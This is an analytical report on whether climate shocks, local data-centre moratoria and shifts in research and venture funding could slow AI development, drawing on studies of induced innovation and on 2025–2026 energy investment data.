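New York offers the clearest example of a climate motive, though climate is only one of the state's concerns. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that during the pause, officials will study how data centres affect the grid, water, air quality and the state's climate goals. The governor also wants developers to help pay for grid upgrades.

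Local opponents more often complain about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of farmland. *Moratorium Nation* (2026) counted at least 222 moratoria on data centres, renewable energy and battery storage in 30 states by April 2026. Some county boards in Iowa, Indiana and Colorado paused data centres together with solar farms, wind turbines or batteries. A board that wanted to cut emissions would be unlikely to stop wind turbines, so these measures look like opposition to large construction projects of any kind.

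Climate damage could limit data centres most directly through water shortages. A large data centre can use 5 million gallons a day, as much as a town of 50,000 people, according to webhosting.today's *11 US states want to ban data centers* (2026). The same article cites an estimate of $10 billion to $58 billion for the water systems that American data centres will need by 2030. Technology companies could afford that, since even the higher figure is about 8% of what the biggest firms were expected to invest in 2026. But in a long drought there may be no water for new pipelines to carry, and a council that has just told residents to stop watering their lawns will find it hard to approve a data centre. Developers can switch to cooling systems that use little water, though these usually need more electricity.

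A disaster could also change public opinion quickly. After a fire at a large battery plant in Moss Landing, California, in January 2025, local governments in California and New York paused battery projects. A deadly blackout during a heatwave might lead local governments to pause data centre projects too, if residents blamed data centres for overloading the grid.

### Whether projects stop, move or build their own power

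Bans sometimes push construction across a border. When Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, many developers built in neighbouring Johor, Malaysia, instead. Singapore began to allow a few again in 2022. American developers have more places to build, but sites with a quick grid connection are scarce, so moving can delay a project by a year or more.

Grid limits also lead developers to supply their own power. In December 2025 Ireland's energy regulator decided that new data centres must provide enough generation or storage to match their demand. Some American lawmakers favour similar "bring your own power" rules. Such rules let AI keep growing and may protect other customers from higher bills, but some developers build gas plants, which work against the climate goals behind New York's pause.

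Local bans and restrictions seem to have had little effect on AI as a whole so far. McGuireWoods estimates that they have blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects, about 9% of what the biggest firms are expected to invest in 2026. If all of those projects had been due in 2026 and none had moved elsewhere, the compute stock would have ended the year 5% to 6% smaller, a delay of about three weeks. The true delay is probably shorter, because the $64 billion includes projects that were delayed rather than blocked.

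New York's pause may matter more than its $10 billion suggests, because large projects with a combined demand of more than 12 gigawatts were waiting for grid connections there. But the queue includes large users other than data centres, and developers often apply for connections they never use. A long pause in Virginia would be a bigger setback, and pauses in several leading states at once could slow AI by months. However, *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that governors and lawmakers in most states were reluctant to follow New York.

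### Failed harvests, migration and conflict

Several climate shocks could also arrive together. Droughts in a few major farming regions might raise food prices, drive people from their homes and topple governments while banks were absorbing losses from storms. Economic estimates are little help with such a combination. Bilal and Känzig's figure should include the cost of any conflicts that followed past warm years, but they can't separate that cost from other damage, and their data don't cover a world 3°C warmer. According to EDHEC, most economic studies also leave out tipping points.

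Evidence that climate causes wars comes mostly from riots and civil wars in poor countries where many people farm. Researchers dispute individual cases, such as whether a severe drought helped start Syria's civil war in 2011. These results can't simply be applied to the United States and China. A war over Taiwan is the conflict most likely to cut off AI chips, and the reasons American officials give for Beijing's timing don't involve the climate.

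## Studies of how research moves toward climate technology

Climate damage is unlikely to leave AI development short of money soon, but it could lead researchers and their funders to switch to other fields. Economists have used patents, seed lists and grant records to study several earlier shifts of this kind. The best-known shift in energy research followed the oil shocks of the 1970s.

### The 1970s surge in energy research

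In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut output and stopped selling to the United States and several of its allies. The price of oil roughly quadrupled within months, and the Iranian revolution caused a second price shock in 1979. Industrial countries set up the IEA in 1974 to coordinate their response, and many paid scientists to look for substitutes for imported oil. By 1980 the agency's member governments were spending 0.1% of GDP on energy research, according to the IEA's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026). They now spend slightly less than 0.05%.

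Those percentages make the decline look worse than it was. The member countries' economies have grown so much that their governments now spend more on energy research than in 1980, even after inflation. Nuclear power's share of the money also fell, from about 60% in the 1970s to about 20% today. If nuclear power still received 60% in 1980, all other energy research received about 0.04% of GDP that year, nearly the same share as today. In that case, almost all of the fall relative to GDP has been in nuclear research.

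Governments cut back on energy research in the 1980s as the emergency passed, with energy prices peaking in 1981 and the oil price collapsing in 1986. Politics also played a part. *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 1999) notes that US federal funding for energy research fell dramatically a year after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981. Funding still hadn't recovered in 2019, when the Energy Department's research budget was 29% below its 1978 level after inflation and more than 75% lower as a share of the economy, according to the think tank ITIF (2019).

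Some of the research led to useful technology long after the surge had ended. Governments funded early work on lithium-ion batteries in the 1970s, and the British public sector paid for the first patent in 1981. Governments also funded nearly all the early work on next-generation geothermal energy, from the 1970s to the 2010s, and private companies have only recently begun to invest heavily in it.

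### Energy prices and patents

Private inventors also turned to energy in the 1970s. Economists call this induced innovation, meaning research that responds to a change in prices or needs. John Hicks introduced the idea in 1932, arguing that when something businesses use becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it.

In the published version of the same paper, Popp (2002) tested this on US patents from 1970 to 1994. He measured each energy technology's share of all successful patent applications, so that changes in how readily inventors file patents in general wouldn't distort the result. He also checked how likely later patents were to cite earlier ones, which indicates how much useful knowledge inventors had to build on.

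In *Lessons From Patents* (Popp, 2003), he reports a long-run elasticity of 0.354. That means a lasting 1% rise in energy prices eventually raises energy patenting by about 0.35%. If prices double, patenting rises by

2^0.354 − 1 ≈ 28%.

The increase takes time because inventors judge future prices partly by past ones. In Popp's model, the share of the full effect that has arrived after n years is

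1 − 0.829ⁿ,

or 17% after one year, 61% after five and 85% after ten.

Solar energy patents rose much faster than the average response of 28% to a doubling of prices. There were 10 in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. The oil embargo began only in October 1973, so that year's increase probably started before it. Popp's 1999 draft suggests that inventors already had some of these ideas and took them "off the shelf" once fuel was expensive enough to make them worth selling.

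The burst was also short. Patenting in most energy technologies peaked in the late 1970s, while prices were still rising and federal support was at its height, so neither cheaper oil nor Reagan's cuts can explain why it began to fall. Popp attributes the decline to diminishing returns. Later energy patents were less likely to be cited, which suggests that inventors had used up many of the easier ideas. In the draft, changes in the quality of existing knowledge affected patenting about twice as much in an average year as changes in energy prices did, though he revised his estimates before publication.

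### Disasters and protective technology

A flood or drought can make people want protection even if it doesn't raise the price of energy. Miao and Popp (2014), in *Necessity as the Mother of Invention*, asked whether countries file more patents on protective technology after a disaster. They followed up to 30 countries for about 25 years and compared each country's patents with its disaster losses in the same year and the previous five. They used country and year terms like those in the studies of temperature and growth.

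The 2013 version of Miao and Popp's paper gives these effects:

| Disaster | Technology | Additional loss | Increase in patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | Earthquake-resistant buildings | 1,000 deaths | 19% to 24% |
| Flood | Flood control | 1,000 deaths | 88% |
| Drought | Drought-resistant crops | $1 billion | About 20% |

A flood that killed 1,000 people would be unusually deadly in most countries that file many patents. For 100 deaths, the increase in patents would be about 9%, which may be only a few patents in a small field.

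A well-prepared country loses fewer people and may also have more inventors, which could distort the comparison. Miao and Popp therefore repeated some of it with physical measures that don't depend on preparation, such as an earthquake's magnitude. The earthquake results were similar. Rainfall predicted flood deaths poorly, so the 88% figure comes only from the simpler comparison and is less reliable.

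Disasters abroad had a much smaller effect on flood-control and crop patents, and they didn't increase patenting of earthquake-resistant buildings. The Potsdam researchers expect climate change to cause the largest losses in poor countries, but rich countries and China do most of the world's research. Floods that kill thousands of people in Bangladesh might therefore do little to change what engineers in California work on.

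### Heat, dust storms and crop breeding

Farming gives the clearest evidence that slow warming can redirect research. Moscona and Sastry (2022), in *Does Directed Innovation Mitigate Climate Damage?*, found that American breeders responded to heat by focusing on improving the crops it damaged, though in theory they could have abandoned those crops and improved the ones that still grew well.

Moscona and Sastry estimated each crop's exposure to damaging heat from where farmers had grown it, temperature records and the highest temperature the plant tolerates. Some crops happened to grow in places that later had many more days of damaging heat. The researchers then counted new varieties in a government list of seeds on sale. Since 1960, changes in extreme heat have led to about 20% more new varieties for the average crop. Patents that mentioned heat, drought or climate change also increased,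 while other patents for the same crops showed no clear change.

Most of the response came in the same decade as the heat, and private companies responded more than public breeders. Breeders showed no sign of acting in advance, so even a profitable, well-organised industry seems to have waited until the damage was happening.

Moscona and Sastry also estimate that innovation prevented 19.9% of the losses in farmland value that warming would otherwise have caused since 1960 (95% interval: 15.3% to 24.5%). They had no direct measure of the innovation available to each county, so they used the heat its crops were exposed to across the country as a proxy. *The Problems with Poor Proxies* re-examines their data and disputes the estimate, arguing that this proxy makes heat look less harmful for reasons unrelated to innovation. The count of new varieties doesn't depend on this proxy, so the evidence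 that breeders changed direction is stronger than the evidence that they prevented a fifth of the damage.

A sudden disaster produced a similar shift. During the Dust Bowl of the 1930s, drought and dust storms stripped the soil from large parts of the American Plains. Moscona (2025), in *Environmental Catastrophe and the Direction of Invention*, compared crops by how much of their land had eroded. Before the disaster, releases of new varieties had followed similar trends for badly affected and less affected crops. Afterwards, breeders released 18% more varieties of the crop with median exposure, and the increase lasted long after the worst years.

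Government breeding programmes did not change focus, so public policy probably didn't drive the shift. Companies such as Pioneer were selling hybrid corn that survived drought better than older types, and farmers bought all that the companies could make. The new varieties don't seem to have raised productivity outside the damaged area. The climate shock redirected research without much help from government, but toward a product that individual farmers would pay for and that mostly helped them cope with dry, damaged land.

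### What additional energy research displaces

Society loses less from a shift toward climate technology if the new research adds to the total than if it replaces other useful work. Popp and Newell (2009), in *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?*, first looked at whole industries and found no sign that more energy research drew money away from industries that did none of it. They then combined patents with the accounts of listed companies to see whether a company that patented more energy inventions patented fewer of other kinds.

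In the alternative energy industry, each additional energy patent meant one fewer patent of another kind. At car companies, additional patents on fuel efficiency, fuel cells or hybrids had no measurable effect on other patents. In a column, Popp links this difference to money. Alternative energy companies patented more when their sales rose, which suggests they couldn't afford to pursue every good idea. Car companies showed no such constraint.

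Displacement can even help the climate. Among 12 oil refining companies, patents for refining and drilling tended to fall when alternative energy patents rose. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense for a company to work less on oil when it expects cleaner energy to be more profitable. Other inventors were 15% more likely to cite alternative energy patents than other patents from the same companies, and 53% more likely to cite energy patents from car companies. Within the refining companies, there was no such difference.

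Big technology companies long had enough cash to add an energy programme without cutting anything else, as the car companies did. Now that they need outside lenders to pay for data centres, a large new programme might displace more of their other research.

A shortage of researchers can cause displacement even when money is plentiful. Popp cites Austan Goolsbee's finding that part of any increase in government research funding ends up as higher pay for scientists and engineers, because their number can't grow quickly. If a government raised energy research spending by 50% in a year and the number of qualified researchers grew by only 10%, spending per researcher would rise by about 36%. Some of that increase would buy equipment, but much of it might go to higher salaries. Popp therefore favours steady increases in funding, which give students a reason to train for the field.

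### The cost of changing fields

Governments can try to hire researchers from other subjects instead of waiting for new researchers. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied how medical scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered grants for particular topics. He found that getting scientists to change topic even slightly took a substantial amount of money. But the scientists who pursued these grants also seemed more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

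Scientists who do move tend to produce work with less impact. Hill and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *The pivot penalty in research*, published in *Nature*. For each of millions of papers, they compared the journals it cited with the journals its authors had cited before:

pivot = 1 − similarity.

A pivot of 0 means the same mix of journals, and a pivot of 1 means no overlap. About 7% of the papers with the smallest pivots were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with about 2% of the papers with the largest. Patents showed a similar penalty, and the penalty has grown over the past five decades.

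By those figures, a scientist making the largest kind of move would produce as much value as by staying only if a successful paper in the new field were worth more than three times as much. That may well be true of some climate problems. Citations are also an imperfect measure of a move's value. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review of an earlier version, says the benefits of pivoting need more study and raises other possible explanations for the penalty, including the timing of rewards. For example, readers might take longer to discover a newcomer's papers. The reviewer also questions the use of journals instead of fields to measure distance.

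### Covid-19 as a fast redirection

In 2020 scientists turned to a new subject faster than they had in decades. Around 4% of the research papers published that year concerned the coronavirus, which was unknown until the end of 2019. Many of the authors came from fields far from virology. Hill and colleagues found that Covid papers had more impact than other papers on average, because so many people needed them. But the penalty still applied among Covid papers, which tended to have less impact the farther their authors had moved from their earlier research.

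The most valuable results came from specialists. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised BioNTech and Pfizer's vaccine that December. BioNTech and Moderna had spent about a decade developing messenger RNA medicines, so they could adapt an existing method, much as solar inventors had in 1974. Governments also removed most of the commercial risk by ordering hundreds of millions of doses before trials had finished.

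Within weeks, a vaccine could also end the emergency for the people who took it. A new way to make steel without coal would need new plants costing billions of dollars and would have no visible effect on the weather for decades. The shift to Covid research therefore suggests how fast scientists can change subject when everything favours it, but a shift to climate research would probably be slower.

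### AI researchers in grids, batteries and materials

Power grids would be the easiest area of climate technology for an AI researcher to move into. Grid operators have to forecast demand, wind and sunshine, then choose the cheapest mix of power plants to run. These are prediction and optimisation problems with plenty of data, so a machine-learning engineer could contribute within months, though getting a cautious power company to trust the new software might take much longer.

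A model can predict how long a battery cell will last using data from its first few charges. But inventing a better cell takes electrochemists, and somebody has to build and test it. At two full charges and discharges a day, a test of 1,000 cycles takes 500 days. AI researchers usually move quickly partly because they can often judge a small training run within a day.

Materials research has the same bottleneck. AI models can generate thousands of candidate compounds for solar cells or carbon filters, far more than chemists can make. A programmer can learn the basic chemistry from books, but laboratory work takes years of practice. It also takes experience to see early that a compound will be too expensive to manufacture or will break down in damp air.

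Programming, statistics and the ability to run large computer experiments carry over to all three fields, but laboratory technique, power engineering and knowledge of safety rules mostly don't. By Hill and colleagues' measure, an AI researcher who built a forecasting model for a grid would make a small pivot, because they would still cite mostly machine-learning journals, while one who left AI to develop a new electrolyte would make a very large pivot. The pivot data mostly predate today's AI models, which can explain unfamiliar chemistry and write analysis software, so the penalty for newcomers may now be smaller. But AI can't shorten a 500-day battery test as easily, except by predicting which tests aren't worth finishing.

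Nobody seems to regularly count the AI researchers who move into energy, so the best evidence is a few well-known cases. In 2025 Liam Fedus, who had led research at OpenAI, co-founded Periodic Labs, which combines AI with automated laboratories to find new materials. His co-founder, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, had led materials research at Google DeepMind. Max Welling, a machine-learning professor in Amsterdam, co-founded CuspAI with a chemist to design materials, including some that capture carbon dioxide.

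All three kept working with AI, and the founders who came from machine learning teamed up with people who knew materials or chemistry. That should keep the pivot penalty small. But because they still use AI, their companies need AI processors and benefit from better models, so moves like theirs do little to slow AI and could add to the demand for it. A government that wanted AI researchers to leave AI altogether would have to match some of the highest salaries in industry, and would get much less from their skills.

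Incentives have recently favoured moving away from climate technology. The IEA reports that large general venture funds shifted their focus from energy to AI in 2025, while US budget cuts left some energy researchers short of money.

### How fast a redirection could be

Redirecting research could produce its first results within one to three years, mostly from ideas that already exist. In Popp's model, about half of the response to higher energy prices comes within four years. Crop breeders took up to a decade to respond. Training new specialists also takes years; a student who starts a doctorate this autumn will finish around 2031.

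Public budgets have usually grown slowly. The IEA wants governments to return to spending 0.1% of GDP on energy research. Before the growth stopped in 2024, public spending on it had risen by about 10% a year for seven years. At that pace, with economies growing by 2% a year, doubling its share of GDP would take

ln 2 / ln(1.10/1.02) ≈ 9 years.

A frightened government could move much faster, as the Covid vaccine orders showed, but it would run into the shortage of specialists sooner.

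### Whether a climate shock would be enough

A deadly heatwave or flood would probably redirect some research even if governments did nothing. Evidence from the Dust Bowl and from later heat in American farming supports this, because farmers had a direct reason to pay for better seed. Homeowners would likewise pay for better cooling, and data-centre operators would pay for heat-tolerant servers.

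Technology that cuts emissions is often harder to sell because its benefits are spread across everyone. Few customers will pay a company to remove a ton of carbon dioxide from the air, for example, unless a government rewards them or taxes pollution. Some clean technology, such as cheap solar panels, already sells because it saves money, but a flood doesn't make solar panels more profitable. None of the disaster studies measured whether floods or droughts led to more research on cutting emissions.

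A war that disrupts fuel supplies may do more for clean energy research than a climate disaster would. In the IEA's survey of energy specialists, 80% put energy security among the top three reasons for energy innovation in 2025, ahead of affordability and emissions. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 gave importers another reason to want domestic energy. Governments can weaken this effect by protecting customers from high prices, as Taiwan's did that year. Domestic energy also isn't always clean. In 1980, for example, the United States set up a corporation to finance fuel made from coal and oil shale. Low-emission technologies now get about 78% of public energy research money, by the IEA's estimate, so a new surge in research would probably be cleaner than the last one.

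Policy also affects what inventors try to improve. Before 1990 most new American coal plants had to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke. Inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at cleaning, since a plant gained nothing by going above 90%. The Clean Air Act of 1990 introduced tradable pollution permits, so cleaner plants could sell the ones they didn't need. According to Popp, the number of scrubber patents then fell, but each year's inventions raised the share of pollution removed by 1.71%.

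A price on pollution may still not be enough to move research toward climate technology. ITIF's *What Do We Know About Environmental Innovation* (2019), a review of the research, concludes that clear performance standards matter too. After a climate disaster, money for flood barriers, cooling and hardier crops would probably come within a few years whatever governments did, but researchers working on carbon removal or clean steel would mostly have to wait for a government to create the market.

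## Whether AI and climate technology compete for resources today

Carbon removal and clean steel may have to wait for governments to create a market, but AI companies are already paying for other kinds of climate technology. They need electricity so badly that they sign contracts for reactors that nobody has built yet. But they also buy turbines, transformers and grid connections that other projects need, and AI start-ups attract investors who used to back energy.

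AI crowds out climate technology when it takes money, equipment or people that climate technology would otherwise have had. It complements climate technology when its growth raises demand for it. AI can do both in the same year, for example by helping companies that build nuclear reactors while making it harder for companies that filter carbon dioxide from the air to find investors.

### Venture capital for energy

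Venture capital is money that investors give young companies in exchange for shares. Energy start-ups raised $27 billion of it in 2025, according to the IEA. That was 10% less than in 2024 and the third yearly fall in a row. AI start-ups took almost 30% of all venture capital according to the IEA's summary, or a third according to its full report. Energy's share fell to just under 7%, from an average of 10% between 2022 and 2024.

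Large general funds have shifted toward AI, which may be part of the reason. Of the 50 largest funds that back energy start-ups, 90% have also financed at least one AI company, and they invested an average of $400 million each in AI in 2025. Smaller funds were less likely to shift toward AI, perhaps because more of them have promised their investors to stay in one field.

The IEA gives other reasons for the decline. First, higher interest rates led investors to back fewer companies and wait longer before doing so. Then the boom in electric cars ended. Venture capital for electric vehicles and their batteries fell from $22 billion to $5 billion in four years, as established manufacturers secured the market and newcomers went bankrupt. Without electric mobility, total venture capital for energy would have been nearly flat. AI therefore explains little of the decline, although investors who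 gave up on cars might have put more into other energy technology if AI had been less attractive.

The 50 largest funds supplied between 20% and 30% of energy venture capital from 2020 to 2025. If those funds would have invested twice as much in energy without AI, energy start-ups missed out on roughly $5 billion to $8 billion in 2025. That would be a serious loss for the start-ups, but it is about 1% of the $700 billion that the biggest technology firms were expected to invest in 2026.

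Energy's falling share is weaker evidence than it looks. If energy start-ups raise E, AI start-ups A and all others O, energy's share is

E / (E + A + O).

The share falls whenever A grows, even if energy funding doesn't fall. This effect was very large in early 2026. *Climate Tech VC Trends* (MacDonagh and Allaway, 2026), a report from the data company PitchBook, puts venture capital for climate technology at $14.3 billion in the first quarter, up from $9.8 billion a year earlier. Yet climate technology's share of all venture capital dropped from 10.6% to 4.3%, because the total grew from about $92 billion to about $333 billion. By the third quarter the worldwide total was only $170.9 billion, according to KPMG figures in Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). A few huge AI deals can therefore change climate technology's share a lot in a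 single quarter.

Removing AI from the IEA's 2025 total gives a fairer comparison. Energy start-ups then have about 10% (7/67) of the rest, which equals their average share of all funding in the three previous years. Those earlier totals included some AI funding, so energy's share of non-AI funding did fall slightly.

### Why the counts disagree

Most other counts of climate funding rose in 2025. Sightline Climate, a data company now called Currence that publishes the newsletter CTVC, counted $40.5 billion, up 8% (CTVC's *$40.5bn and 8% uptick as power demand drives ’25 investment* (2026)). BloombergNEF also found a rise (Bloomberg's *Global Climate Tech Investment Up For First Time Since 2022* (2025)). For the first half of 2026, Sightline counted $26.1 billion, up 55% (CTVC's *H1'26 climate tech funding up 55% to $26bn, thanks to data centers* (2026)), but data from Net Zero Insights show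 a small fall (Latitude Media's *How the 2026 climate tech market is shaping up so far* (2026)).

| Source | What it counts | Amount | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | Start-ups developing their own energy technology | $27 billion in 2025 | −10% |
| CTVC | Venture and growth-stage investment in climate companies, including low-carbon data centres | $40.5 billion in 2025 | +8% |
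| CTVC | The same | $26.1 billion in the first half of 2026 | +55% |
| MacDonagh and Allaway | Venture capital for climate companies, including food and land use | $43.3 billion in 2025 | +3% |
| Latitude Media | Private funding, about a quarter of it debt | $41.3 billion in the first half of 2026 | −5% |
| Bloomberg | Money from private and public investors | $56 billion in the first nine months of 2025 | Already above all of 2024 |

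The IEA leaves out companies that raise money to install technology that others invented, because it wants to measure innovation. But Currence includes companies that build data centres powered by clean energy. Two of these, DayOne and Nscale, raised $6.5 billion in the first half of 2026, a quarter of Currence's total.

Data centres explain nearly all of the 55% rise. They took 34% of the money, up from 3% a year earlier, according to ImpactAlpha's *AI power demand revives climate tech funding* (2026). The total a year earlier was 26.1/1.55, or $16.8 billion. Without data centres, funding therefore went from

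0.97 × 16.8 ≈ $16.3 billion to 0.66 × 26.1 ≈ $17.2 billion,

a rise of about 5%. A data centre that runs on clean power is better for the climate than one that runs on gas, but it still adds to electricity demand, so counting it as climate technology is generous.

But the 5% may understate growth elsewhere. Green Builder Media's *Where the smart money is going* (2026) reports that PitchBook's total for the first half of 2026 was $29.2 billion, 52% more than a year earlier. The three largest first-quarter deals in that total went to companies that make concrete additives, home energy systems and software for utilities.

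The newest figures conflict as well. A November headline on PitchBook's *Climate Tech* page announces a record third quarter, driven by demand from data centres, whereas Sustainability Online's *Climate tech funding stood at $19.6 billion in Q3 2026* (2026) reports a fall of 7.6% from the second quarter. The IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026) was more pessimistic than either, projecting in May that energy venture capital would fall to $18 billion in 2026. But the IEA based this on early data from one quarter, and companies that track deals often add deals to their records months later.

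Estimates of AI's share vary even more. Under PitchBook's broad definition, AI accounted for 64.3% of the value of American venture deals in 2025 by the third quarter (Fortune, 2025). The IEA's much lower figure covers the whole world and excludes start-ups that only apply AI models in other industries.

### Which technologies gain and which lose

AI companies want power that is available all day, and investors are funding technologies that can help supply it. Nuclear fission and fusion took 44% of the $14.4 billion in energy investment that Currence counted in 2025, or about $6.3 billion. Storage and small local power systems took another 24%. Next-generation geothermal companies raised nearly $1 billion, a record, and half of it went to the American company Fervo Energy. In 2026, Fervo raised another $1.9 billion in the largest clean-energy initial public offering ever, and the reactor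 developer X-energy raised $1 billion in its own offering.

Start-ups working on grids and other power equipment have gained too. They raised $3.1 billion in 2025, which was 11% of energy venture capital, up from less than 3% just after the pandemic.

Carbon companies had their weakest half-year since 2020 in the first half of 2026, when share investment in them fell by 61%. Funding for low-carbon fuels fell by 56%. Neither technology has an obvious customer in the data-centre industry, but AI doesn't explain the whole decline. American subsidies for low-carbon fuels were ending, and European buyers were waiting for policy reviews. Some money for carbon removal also now comes from customers who pay for future removals in advance instead of buying shares.

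Young companies also struggled. The IEA counted about 700 energy start-ups that raised money in 2025, compared with an average of 1,000 a year from 2022 to 2024. Those raising money for the first time received $1 billion, half as much as in 2024. Currence found that seed funding, usually a company's first substantial investment, fell by 20% in 2025, while investment in the most mature start-ups rose by 78%. Since 2022, however, early-stage funding has fallen by only 20%, compared with 40% for later-stage funding, so the recent shift toward large, established start-ups partly reverses an earlier decline in their funding.

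Specialist climate funds are on course for their worst fundraising year since 2015, even though investors are putting large sums into the technologies they back. Rozmaryn (2026), in *Climate VC fundraising is on track for its worst year since 2015*, welcomes this as the way climate technology succeeds, because if general investors will invest in reactors and batteries for profit, the industry no longer depends on people who care about the climate. That is a fair point for reactors and batteries, but a company that removes carbon dioxide may still need specialist funds, since it has little to sell to a data centre.

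General investors may also leave quickly. *Data centers drive a surge in climate tech funding* (McDonnell, 2026) quotes a description of the newcomers as "tourists", and CTVC warns that nothing obvious would replace demand from AI if it faltered. A nuclear start-up that plans to sell its first power in the 2030s is relying on its customers still wanting that power then.

### Research budgets

Venture capital is the smallest of the three main sources of money for energy research and development. Governments spent about $55 billion in 2025, 2% less than the year before, and companies spent $160 billion in 2024 by the IEA's narrower count of corporate research. By these figures, venture capital provides about a ninth of the total, so AI could take a large part of it without reducing energy research much overall. But start-ups may develop technology that big companies neglect.

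Corporate research budgets depend mostly on sales. The IEA finds that many companies spend a very stable share of their revenue on research, so a carmaker is more likely to cut battery research because its car sales fall than because Microsoft builds a data centre. Corporate energy research grew by only 1% in 2024, the slowest rate since 2015 apart from the pandemic year of 2020.

Public research budgets fell partly because the European Union had committed unusually large sums to demonstration projects in 2023 and the United States cut federal energy research by 8% in 2025. The IEA thinks competition from AI and defence may have contributed. Defence is at least as plausible a competitor as AI, because the EU's spending on defence research has more than doubled since 2020, to $17 billion. A new surge in public energy research like that of the 1970s would have to compete with both.

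### Energy investment and the Iran war

The world will invest about $3.4 trillion in energy in 2026, 5% more than in 2025, according to the IEA. Around $2.2 trillion of this will go to renewables, nuclear power, grids, storage, low-emission fuels, efficiency and electrification. Most of that $2.2 trillion pays for building technology that already works. The largest technology firms' $700 billion of investment is about a fifth of the energy total and slightly more than the $665 billion the world spends each year on renewable power projects.

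The Iran war has changed these plans less than one might expect, because companies had already committed about three quarters of the year's investment before it began. Its effects so far point in different directions:

- More than 30 energy sites in the Middle East suffered damage, and repairs will cost tens of billions of dollars. Gulf investors may have less money for projects abroad as a result.
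- Importers have looked for energy at home. In the first quarter, the Philippines bought three times as many Chinese solar panels as a year earlier, and some 20 countries had announced new efficiency policies by May.
- Coal has benefited too. Investment in coal supply should reach $180 billion in 2026, the most since 2012, and the war may lead Asian countries to keep old coal plants running longer.
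- Fear of inflation raised long-term interest rates.

Higher interest rates hurt solar and wind more than gas, because nearly all the cost of a solar farm comes at the start. The yearly payment on a loan of $1 over n years at interest rate r is

r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ).

Over 25 years, the yearly payment on each dollar borrowed is 7.1 cents at 5% interest and 7.8 cents at 6%, so one extra percentage point makes the loan about 10% more expensive to repay. Higher rates affect a gas plant less, because its largest cost is usually fuel. AI companies could have the same effect as the war if they borrowed enough to push up interest rates for everyone. Venture capital figures would not show this crowding out, and nobody seems to have measured it.

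Global clean investment was 17% lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Rhodium Group's *Clean Investment Monitor* (2026), though the war doesn't seem to be the cause. Investment fell by 28% in the first quarter, which was two thirds over when the war began, and then rose by 5% in the second. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz raised demand for solar panels and electric cars in some regions, but Rhodium found no worldwide surge. Rhodium counts spending on clean power, vehicles and factories, whereas much of the growth the IEA expects is in grids.

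Rhodium's figures are weaker evidence that AI is crowding out clean energy than they first appear. Clean investment in the first half of 2026 was about $160 billion lower than a year earlier, while the largest technology firms were raising their own investment by about $150 billion per half-year. But the decline came mainly from China, which had exposed new wind and solar farms to market prices and ended a tax exemption for buyers of electric cars. Developers and drivers had rushed to buy before the rules changed. In the United States, where most of the AI money went, investment in new wind and solar power held steady or grew.

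### Turbines, transformers and grid connections

Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and those built mainly for AI used 50% more. The IEA expects consumption at the AI sites to triple by 2030. It has barely changed its central forecast for all data centres since 2025, because shortages of equipment and chips are holding back construction. By contrast, BloombergNEF raised its forecast for American data centres in 2035 by 83% between December 2025 and mid-2026, to 194 gigawatts, ImpactAlpha reports.

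Competition is easiest to see in the market for gas turbines. Orders for gas-fired power plants reached 130 gigawatts in 2025, the most in 25 years, and American data centres were a major reason. Nearly all of the $28 billion of turbines ordered for on-site power were for technology companies' projects. The IEA says demand in the United States and the Middle East will leave fewer turbines for other countries over the next few years.

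A shortage of gas turbines could help or harm the climate. A country that can't build a gas plant may install solar panels and batteries instead, or it may keep burning coal.

Slow grid connections make the turbine shortage worse, because a data centre without a connection needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses. A one-gigawatt site therefore needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of gas plant. Only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects that the IEA tracks by satellite in the United States had started clearing land or building. The rest may never need their turbines, but any orders already placed for those projects still delay other buyers.

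Transformers are a clearer case of direct competition, because data centres, wind farms and solar farms all need them. The IEA expects spending on grids to rise by nearly 20% in 2026, to $550 billion, but part of that increase reflects higher prices for transformers and cables. Those prices hurt solar developers more than AI companies. Solar farms cost about $0.7 billion per gigawatt, while Soliman's estimate for AI computing was $30 billion to $50 billion. If the transformers for a gigawatt of either cost $30 million and that price doubled, the cost of the solar farm would rise by about 4% and that of the data centre by no more than 0.1%. Data centre owners can therefore easily outbid solar developers when transformers are scarce.

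Grid connections are harder to judge because their effect depends on location. A data centre draws power from the grid and a wind farm supplies it, so building them near each other might ease the load on a shared power line. If they are far apart, they may compete for the same engineers and need two separate grid upgrades.

Solar panels and batteries, by contrast, are plentiful. Rhodium reports that factories can make far more of both than the world buys, which has pushed down prices and profits. An AI company that orders batteries to smooth out its power use is therefore mostly using spare factory capacity. Panels would not run short either. Data centres used about 70 terawatt-hours more in 2025 than in 2024. If a gigawatt of panels produces 1.4 terawatt-hours a year, 50 gigawatts would match that increase over a year, though they would not supply power at night. The IEA's figures imply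 that the world installed about 570 gigawatts of solar in 2025.

So AI is more likely to crowd out climate technology where factories are full, as with transformers, and to help it where factories have spare capacity, as with batteries. The shortages should ease as manufacturers expand, but after earlier slumps, turbine and transformer makers may hesitate to build new factories for customers whose demand could collapse.

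### Clean-power contracts

AI companies help clean energy most directly by promising to buy it. In a power purchase agreement, a customer agrees to buy a plant's electricity for a number of years, often at a fixed price. The plant's developer can then borrow against the agreement. Technology companies signed about 40% of corporate power purchase agreements in 2025, according to the IEA, and their demand has supported small reactors and advanced geothermal power. Google went further in December 2025 and agreed to buy a clean-energy developer, Intersect Power, for $4.75 billion.

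These contracts help only if they add clean power that would not otherwise have been generated. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which gave the owner a reason to restart it. Amazon has a contract with Susquehanna, a nuclear plant in the same state that was already running. Other customers would have used Susquehanna's electricity, and they may now have to get theirs from gas.

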